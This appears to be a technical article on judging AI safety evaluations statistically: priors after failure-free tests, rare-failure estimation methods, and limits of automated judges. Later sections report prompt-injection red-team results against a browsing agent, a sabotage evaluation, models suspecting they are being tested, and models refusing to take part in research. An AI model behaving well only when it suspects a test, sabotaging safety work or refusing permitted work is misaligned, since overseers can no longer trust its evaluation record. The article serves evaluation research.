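A test needs more prompts when they resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.09, matching 298 independent trials takes about 55 templates under this correction. Kaur calls the correction a heuristic and prefers to model the clustering directly. For a clean test, the beta model of clustering from the previous section needs only about 42 templates.

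### How far a clean test can move belief

An assessor can separate the contribution of the data from that of the prior by comparing two specific failure rates. Let p₁ be a rate that would be unacceptable and p₀ a lower one that would be acceptable. A clean test of n trials has probability (1 − p₁)^n under the first and (1 − p₀)^n under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

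Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the odds of p₁ against p₀ after the test equal the prior odds multiplied by Λ. Two assessors who start from very different odds must still agree on Λ if they agree on the two rates and on the independence of the trials.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result could shift these odds in a limited number of trials. The strongest evidence of safety is a test with no failures. With 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, such a test gives a Λ of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 43.5%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without a failure are enough to shift the odds tenfold.

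In the running example, 200 trials without a failure shift the odds toward a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 2.7. Even if the alternative to 1% is a model that never fails, the factor is only 7.5.

The logarithm of Λ grows in proportion to n, so a difference between priors can be expressed as a number of additional clean prompts. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, an assessor who starts with odds ten times less favourable needs about 457 more clean prompts to reach the same conclusion. At 0.1% and 0.05%, the assessor needs about 4,600 more. The required shift in odds also depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

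Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In a comparison of 1% and 0.5% failure rates using 520 prompts, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. In a comparison of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.54 and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

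The calculation leaves out every rate except the two that the assessor chose. A threshold claim compares all the rates below 1% with all the rates above it, and the prior determines the weight of each rate within those ranges. In the running example, the 200 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of "below 1%" by about 650 under the uniform prior and about 310 under the Jeffreys prior. Both factors are far larger than 2.7 because both priors put much of their probability on rates such as 20% or 50%, which the test nearly rules out. The two factors also differ, which shows that the effect of the data depends on the prior when the hypotheses are ranges. Comparing only two rates avoids this dependence only by assuming that the true rate is one of them.

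Since Λ depends on the gap between two probabilities, one trial of a more discriminating test can provide as much evidence as many trials of a weaker one. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts when the failure rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Both success rates need to be known, and measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. An error in either rate produces an error in the conclusion.

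### Counting failures in an altered model

Importance sampling makes failures observable by drawing replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often. Each failure is weighted by how likely the reply is under the original model relative to the altered one. If 300 of 1,000 sampled replies are failures, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the estimated failure rate is 0.3/1,000, or 0.03%.

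In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that running each prompt only once can miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when they took its most likely reply to each. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

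Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine an altered model with extrapolation. Their method is for failures that safety training has made rare, and it has three steps:

1. Amplify. Reverse the change that the training made to the model's output probabilities, by an adjustable amount, so that failures become more common.
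2. Locate. Sample replies at many settings without checking them for failures, and measure how far the model's output has moved from its starting point. Use this to choose a setting where failures should be frequent but their rate has not begun to level off.
3. Estimate. Check about 1,000 replies at that setting. The count gives the failure rate there, and the probabilities of the failed replies give the slope of its logarithm. Follow a straight line with that slope back to the original model.

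One test case is a model trained to write code that compares secret tokens safely. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose timing can leak information. At the chosen setting, 124 of 1,024 replies failed. With that many failures, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give estimates of the amplified rate that differ by only 0.3%. The slope matters far more, because the line has to be extended from a rate of 12% down to one in 100,000, a 12,000-fold fall. Over that range, a 10% error in the slope changes the answer by a factor of about 2.6.

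For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. In a related comparison, checking the same number of replies without amplification found no failures for 30 of 49 targets. But each of the 41 targets had at least five failures in its direct count, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy at rates too low to measure by direct count. The evidence also comes from a single model family, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

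Reichherzer and colleagues also apply importance sampling to the same replies as a cross-check. The straight line can fail if the logarithm of the rate doesn't fall in a straight line. Importance sampling doesn't need that assumption, but it can't count a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces. In one coding task, none of the original model's failures appeared among the amplified ones. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the direct count, and the top of its 95% interval was only 2% of that count, while the straight line gave 1.31 times the direct count. For an earlier version of the model on the same task, the line was five times too high and importance sampling was nearly right. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a warning, but agreement is less informative because both can be wrong in the same direction. For a third target, both were too low, at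 12% and 4% of the direct count.

### Searching for rarer failures

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train an altered copy of the model until a chosen event becomes common, while penalising changes that would make the copy produce the event in only a few ways. They then apply importance sampling as usual. To check their estimates, they needed events whose true probability they could calculate, so most of their 319 events are the appearance of a particular word or part of a word in a short text. The rarest have probabilities of about one in a billion.

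For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 128 samples after training put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth, on average. Direct sampling needed more than 800 times as much computation for the same accuracy, even after counting the computation used for training. The advantage was smaller for events that required several words. For the rarest of these, it was 35-fold if the words had to appear in order and 11-fold if they could appear in any order. For an event that occurred once in about 400 texts, training used far more computation than it saved.

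The hardest error to detect occurs when the altered copy never produces one kind of failure. If that kind makes up 80% of the original model's failures, the estimate will be about five times too low, yet the observed samples may look consistent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove from the observed weights that the copy covers every route to the event.

Weighted ensemble sampling does not require an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many replies from the original model and pause them at intervals. They group the partial replies by signs of how each is likely to end, copy those in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones. Each copy carries a share of the weight of the reply it came from, so the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, and the choice of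 grouping affects only how much the estimate varies.

That variation can be large. In a test on toxic story generation, with a true rate of about 1.2 in 100,000 and 14,336 samples per run, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Its estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so a single run could still be far off. Random grouping was less efficient than direct sampling and returned zero in 91% of runs, which again leaves the assessor with a test that found no failures. The true rate was itself estimated from about a million direct samples, which at that rate contain only about 13 failures, so differences of a few percent between the better groupings mean little.

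Sampling from the original model has a practical advantage when assessors later widen the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues reused one set of samples after lowering the toxicity threshold for a failure. At the widest definition, the two methods that relied on altered sampling gave estimates about 60% too low, while most versions of the weighted ensemble were within about 2% of the reference.

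### Forecasting from near misses

Most of these methods estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. The failure rate over a distribution of inputs also depends on prompts the assessor didn't try, and a few unusually risky ones may account for most of the failures. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

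*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how risky the worst prompts will be in a larger collection. It measures each test prompt's probability q of producing the behaviour, which can be informative even if no sampled reply has failed. It then converts each q to a score, −log(−log q), and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly linear in that score. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in n will exceed.

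Suppose that one prompt in 100 scores above −2, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to 1.1%. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the expected highest score by 0.5, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should score about −0.5 and fail 19% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested such straight-line forecasts with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The gap was wider for forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given failure probability, where the straight-line method was wrong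 by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average and the normal distribution by 3.3 to 4. Both methods used the same test prompts, so the difference came from the assumed shape of the tail, which affects these forecasts as the prior affects an estimate after a test with no failures.

Forecasts from the straight line have not always been accurate. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They trace the error to three sources. Random variation in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up, and a curve in the tail can push it either way. A rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test pushes it down, and fitting the line more carefully cannot correct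 for that.

The third source is another form of the zero-numerator problem, in which the test contains no prompts of a certain kind rather than no failures. If a kind of prompt never appears among 1,000 test prompts, it could still make up 0.3% of use, by the rule of three. Jones and colleagues studied increases in scale of at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even under that assumption, a small test can miss kinds of prompt that matter.

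Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its highest risks follow the line. In two experimental settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Only a developer can do this. Outside assessors may also be unable to use most of the methods above, which need the model's output probabilities, internal activity or weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs none of these and applies it to 12 models, but it measures only excessive use of computing resources.

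### Testing the assumptions that replace the prior

A test with no failures can't show which prior is right about very low failure rates, but an assessor can often check a sampling method or an extrapolation against cases with a known answer. To check a straight-line extrapolation from an amplified model, the assessor can count failures directly at an intermediate setting, where they are rarer than at the starting point but still common enough to measure. To check importance sampling, the assessor can repeat the estimate with a differently altered model and see whether new kinds of failure appear. To check a forecast across prompts, the assessor can fit the line to a small part of the test set and see how well it predicts the highest scores in the rest. This can reveal a curved tail, but not a kind of prompt missing from the whole set.

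Direct trials are also more useful once there is an estimate to test. Suppose a method puts the failure rate at one in 100,000 and the assessor worries that this is ten times too low. If it is, about 30,000 direct trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If none appears, the odds shift by a factor of 15 in favour of the estimate over the tenfold higher rate. Supporting the claim that the rate is below one in 100,000 with failure-free trials alone would take about 300,000 of them under the uniform prior.

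Which estimation method does best can depend on how errors are scored. A common score based on the logarithm of the estimate becomes infinite when a method returns zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The score is also "proper", meaning that reporting an honest best estimate gives the best expected score. Parulekar and Liu compared methods on small language models, for events with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. When the two kinds of error counted about equally, their own method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied for best on the other. When underestimates were penalized heavily, an older method could do best because it tended to overestimate.

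An assessor can use an estimation method's track record to set part of the prior. Suppose the method of Reichherzer and colleagues put a model's failure rate at 0.03%. About 90% of their estimates were within a factor of three, which would support 90% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.1%. With that much confidence, 83 trials without a failure guarantee at least a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, whatever the rest of the prior is. Others can examine the record behind this confidence, but it applies only if the new model and failure resemble those in the record.

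Only 12 targets involved complete functions, and none of the straight-line estimates for them was wrong by more than a factor of ten. If those targets were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an error that large would be 21% under the uniform prior and 14.5% under the Jeffreys prior. The targets came from just five programming tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

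## How should an evaluator check whether a result rests on the prior?

An evaluator should choose the claim and several different priors before the test, and calculate the verdict under each prior afterwards. If the verdicts differ, the conclusion rests on the prior. Distances between posteriors can't replace this comparison, but they help readers see how large the disagreement is.

### The procedure

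1. State the claim, the standard and the deployment volume. In the running example, the claim is that the failure rate is below 1%, and the standard is a posterior probability of 95%. Suppose the developer also expects 100,000 uses. The volume has to be in the same unit as the trials, so if each trial is an attack, the evaluator needs the expected number of attacks, not of users.
2. Choose the priors before seeing any data. The uniform and Jeffreys priors belong in the set because readers will ask about them. At least one other prior should be sceptical, with much of its probability on rates somewhat above the threshold.
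3. Report the verdict and the upper credible bound under each prior.
4. Report the distance between the two posteriors that are furthest apart, in two forms. Multiplying the Wasserstein distance by the deployment volume gives the gap in expected failures, at least very nearly in the examples below. Raising e to the distance on the natural-log scale gives a typical factor by which the two posteriors disagree about the rate.
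5. Find a prior at which the verdict changes, and judge whether anyone would hold it. After a clean test, a simple way is to start from Beta(a, 1) with a small a, the number of imaginary failures, and raise it until the claim no longer passes.
6. Publish n and k, with a description of what counted as a trial and as a failure, so that readers can apply their own priors.

A suitable sceptical prior for the running example is Beta(2, 98), which is equivalent to two failures in 100 earlier trials. Its mean is 2%, twice the threshold.

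| Prior | Probability of "below 1%" | Verdict | 95% upper bound | Expected failures in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 95.5% | accepted | 0.95% | 249 |
| Uniform | 86.7% | not accepted | 1.48% | 495 |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 98) | 80.1% | not accepted | 1.58% | 667 |

The Jeffreys and sceptical posteriors are furthest apart, at 0.42 percentage points, or 418 failures in 100,000 uses. On the log scale, their failure rates typically differ by a factor of seven. The verdict changes at 0.54 imaginary failures in the prior. The Jeffreys prior has 0.5, and it is hard to imagine an argument for 0.5 that would rule out 0.54, so the conclusion rests on the prior.

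The sceptical prior gives the claim a probability of 26% before the test, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, but it gives the claim less support after the test. The 200 clean trials nearly rule out the high failure rates behind most of the uniform prior's doubt, but they are weaker evidence against the rates of 1% to 4% behind the sceptical prior's doubt. The number of clean trials needed to accept the claim is therefore a better measure of how demanding a prior is than the probability it gives the claim before the test. Acceptance takes 191 clean trials under the Jeffreys prior, 298 under the uniform prior and 374 under the sceptical prior.

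### Two published results

AI developers often publish counts that readers can check this way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports two clean results.

In a refusal test, Anthropic gave the model 300 election-related requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy and are based on patterns in real use. The model gave no harmful responses on claude.ai, the company's consumer product.

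The other test concerns prompt injection against a model that operates a web browser. Anthropic built 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who had ten attempts in each. With "auto mode" on, one safeguard screens incoming data and another blocks dangerous actions, and no attempt succeeded. Each environment is one trial, and the trial counts as a failure if any of the ten attempts succeeds.

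Anthropic gives no threshold for either result. The table uses 2% for both, with a sceptical prior of Beta(2, 48), whose mean is again twice the threshold. The assumed sample sizes are 100,000 harmful election requests and 100,000 attacked browsing sessions.

| | Election requests, 0 of 300 | Browser attacks, 0 of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "below 2%", Jeffreys | 99.95% | 97.8% |
| Probability of "below 2%", uniform | 99.8% | 92.8% |
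| Probability of "below 2%", sceptical | 99.3% | 87.3% |
| 95% upper bounds, in the same order | 0.64%, 0.99%, 1.35% | 1.48%, 2.28%, 2.64% |
| Expected failures in 100,000, in the same order | 166, 331, 571 | 385, 763, 1,117 |
| Largest distance, as expected failures | about 405 | about 730 |
| Largest distance, as a typical factor | about 9 | about 8 |
| Verdict | accepted under all three | depends on the prior |

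The claim about election requests holds up, because a sceptic who expects a 4% failure rate could overturn it only by holding that belief as firmly as if they had already seen about four failures in 107 trials. Results from Anthropic's other recent models don't support such a belief, since their harmless rates on this benchmark ranged from 99.33% to 100%. Even the least favourable prior supports the claim if the assessor starts with only 6% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

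The browser claim fails this check because two standard priors give different verdicts. The verdict changes at about 0.81 imaginary failures, which lies between the Jeffreys prior's 0.5 and the uniform prior's 1. Under the least favourable prior, the assessor would need to start with 61% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% to accept the claim.

Giving full weight to the previous model's record is hard to defend, because both models faced the same 129 environments and the older record provides little evidence about attacks outside that set. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed in one of those environments with the same safeguards. Adding its record to the uniform prior as 129 extra trials raises the probability of the browser claim to 96.6%.

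The 2% threshold was applied after Anthropic published the results, so a stricter one is worth testing. At 1%, the election claim narrowly passes under the uniform prior, with a posterior probability of 95.1%. Under the sceptical prior for that threshold, Beta(2, 98), the probability is 90.9%, so the verdict now depends on the prior. The browser claim fails at 1% under all three priors, so the refusal to accept it is also robust.

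The election result also applies only to the model tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports slightly lower election results, though the difference is within the margin of error.

### How the check can be gamed or misread

The easiest way to produce agreement is to choose similar priors. In the running example, a developer could truthfully report that the claim passes under Beta(1/2,1/2), Beta(0.45,0.45) and Beta(1/3,1/3). All three need fewer than 200 clean trials, and publishing the number for each would reveal that none of them requires much evidence. A critic can game the check in the opposite direction by adding a prior so pessimistic that no feasible test could satisfy it. The fifth step guards against this by requiring the critic to explain why someone would hold that prior.

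A developer can also choose the threshold after seeing the data. The browser result fails the check at 2%, but at 3% the claim passes under the Jeffreys prior, the uniform prior and a sceptical prior with a mean of 6%. Readers can guard against this by looking at the upper bounds, which don't depend on the threshold if the priors stay fixed.

The choice of unit matters even more. Treating the browser test's 1,290 attempts as independent trials, instead of counting its 129 environments, would lower the uniform prior's upper bound from 2.28% to 0.23%. But the attempts do not appear to be independent. In Anthropic's results without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded with extended thinking on. Independent attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success in about 40 environments, but the successes came from only 11. Some environments are much easier to attack than others, so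 ten attempts in one environment provide far less information than attempts in ten different environments.

News reports can omit this information. VentureBeat reported that an attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 0% success rate across 200 attempts in a coding environment. Those figures match the running example, but "200 attempts" could describe a whole test or one scenario in it, since the coding test for Opus 5 gives the attacker 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. A reader has to know which before choosing n.

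Reporting only the raw distance makes almost any clean result look robust. For the browser test, the Jeffreys and uniform posteriors are only 0.38 percentage points apart, yet the two priors lead to different verdicts on the 2% claim. The log-scale factor doesn't identify the fragile result either, because it is larger for the election test, where both priors lead to the same verdict, than for the browser test.

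Some readers will mistake a count of zero for a rate of zero. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the browser result. Under the uniform prior, that result is compatible with successful attacks in up to 2.28% of environments like those in the test. The zero also applies to the model with its safeguards. Without the safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments with extended thinking on and in 15 with it off.

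### What agreement among priors cannot show

Every posterior in the check combines a different prior with the same likelihood. If the likelihood is wrong, all the posteriors are wrong, but they may still agree closely.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines what an attack success rate is meant to estimate as a probability that depends on a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack. A real test replaces the ideal criterion with a judge, often another AI model, and the distribution with a particular set of prompts. Varying the prior on the failure rate can't expose an error in either replacement, because neither depends on that prior.

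Suppose a judge detects a share s of the true failures. A test then shows no failures with probability (1 − sp)^n instead of (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound under the uniform prior is divided by s. If the judge in the running example misses half of the failures, the bound doubles from 1.48% to about 3%. The probability that the failure rate is below 1% falls from 86.7% to 63% under the uniform prior and from 95.5% to 84% under the Jeffreys prior. Both assessors should now decline the claim, so the one who used the Jeffreys prior and trusted the judge was wrong to accept it.

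Misses on this scale do occur. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The table shows how many of these 48 were missed by each of four evaluators, and how the same detection rate would affect the running example.

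| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | Upper bound after 200 clean trials, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 1.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 2.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 5.5% |

These detection rates come from one annotator's labels and would probably differ for other kinds of harm. Of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses, for example, 23 were replies to requests for misinformation, a category it doesn't cover.

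A judge that missed half of the failures would also weaken the election result. The probability that the failure rate is below 2% would be 95.1% under the uniform prior, still high enough to accept the claim, but only about 91% under the sceptical prior. The verdict passed the earlier check, but it would now depend on the choice of prior.

Judges also raise false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified samples and found that AI judges were on average only slightly better than chance at recognising successful attacks, and that their false alarms inflated reported success rates. False alarms can't explain a count of zero, but they matter when the count is small. Evaluators often have people review the replies that the judge flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find failures the judge missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged replies helps little when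 failures are rare, since even at a true rate of 1%, a sample of 100 would contain about one failure. Giving the judge known failures and counting how many it catches is more efficient.

Even a perfectly consistent evaluator has to apply some definition of a successful attack. One of the Llama models answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Across all eight evaluators, the success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some of that spread comes from mistakes, such as flagging refusals because they mention bombs, and some from different views of what counts as harm.

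Changing the cut-off for a success can reverse a conclusion. One evaluator scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gives a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gives 1.3%. Under both the uniform and Jeffreys priors, the probability that the rate is below 3% is under 1% with the first cut-off and over 99% with the second. An evaluator who compared only the priors would find near-perfect agreement at either cut-off and miss the reversal.

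Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. There is less room for dispute when success is a concrete event than when it depends on judging whether a reply is harmful. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, a program inside each environment checks whether the injected attack worked.

Changing the prior can't show whether the test prompts represent deployment. The 300 election prompts were single requests, so no prior on their failure rate could reveal how often the model fails in longer conversations. Anthropic also ran 12 election scenarios, ten times each, in which a simulated user escalates over several turns. On claude.ai, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 91% of these 120 conversations. If the other 9% count as failures and such conversations made up more than about 22% of harmful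 election use, the overall failure rate would exceed 2% even if the model never failed on a single request. The 22% is only a rough guide because the two tests use different grading standards.

The mismatch can also make a test too pessimistic. Anthropic selected the browser environments so that the model always sees the attack, whereas an attack on an ordinary web page may go unread. If few browsing sessions contain an attack, the failure rate per session is also much lower than the rate per attack.

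If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its clean record is weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated work at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but all the ones people reviewed were false alarms.

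Two of the models often mentioned that they might be in a test. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Both models also frequently refused to take part in the research. Refusing may be a problem in itself, but it is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage a task it had accepted.

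An evaluator can account for test recognition in the same way as a judge's misses. Suppose a model recognises 36.3% of the trials in the running example as tests, never fails in those, and never mistakes deployment for a test. The evaluator can then observe only 63.7% of the failures that the same inputs would cause in deployment. The uniform prior's upper bound rises from 1.48% to 2.3%, and the probability that the failure rate is below 1% falls to 72%. At a recognition rate of 90%, the bound would be about 15%. If the model recognised every trial, the evaluator could learn nothing about deployment from any number of clean results.

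The share of cases in which a model mentions a test only roughly approximates this recognition rate. It can be too high, because Souly and colleagues found that models often mention the possibility of a test and then carry on as if the situation were real. It can also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic analysed its internal activity and found cases in which it was aware of a grader without mentioning it.

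More realistic tests solve part of the problem. Souly and colleagues imitated the tools and format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, closely enough that models could not reliably tell simulated routine tasks from real ones. The models could still identify the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues point out that the same tasks would probably raise the same suspicion in deployment, so the test would still be representative. The calculation above would then overstate the correction. To find out whether deployment does raise the same suspicion, an evaluator needs evidence of how the model behaves on such tasks in real use, which neither the clean trials nor any prior on the failure rate can provide.
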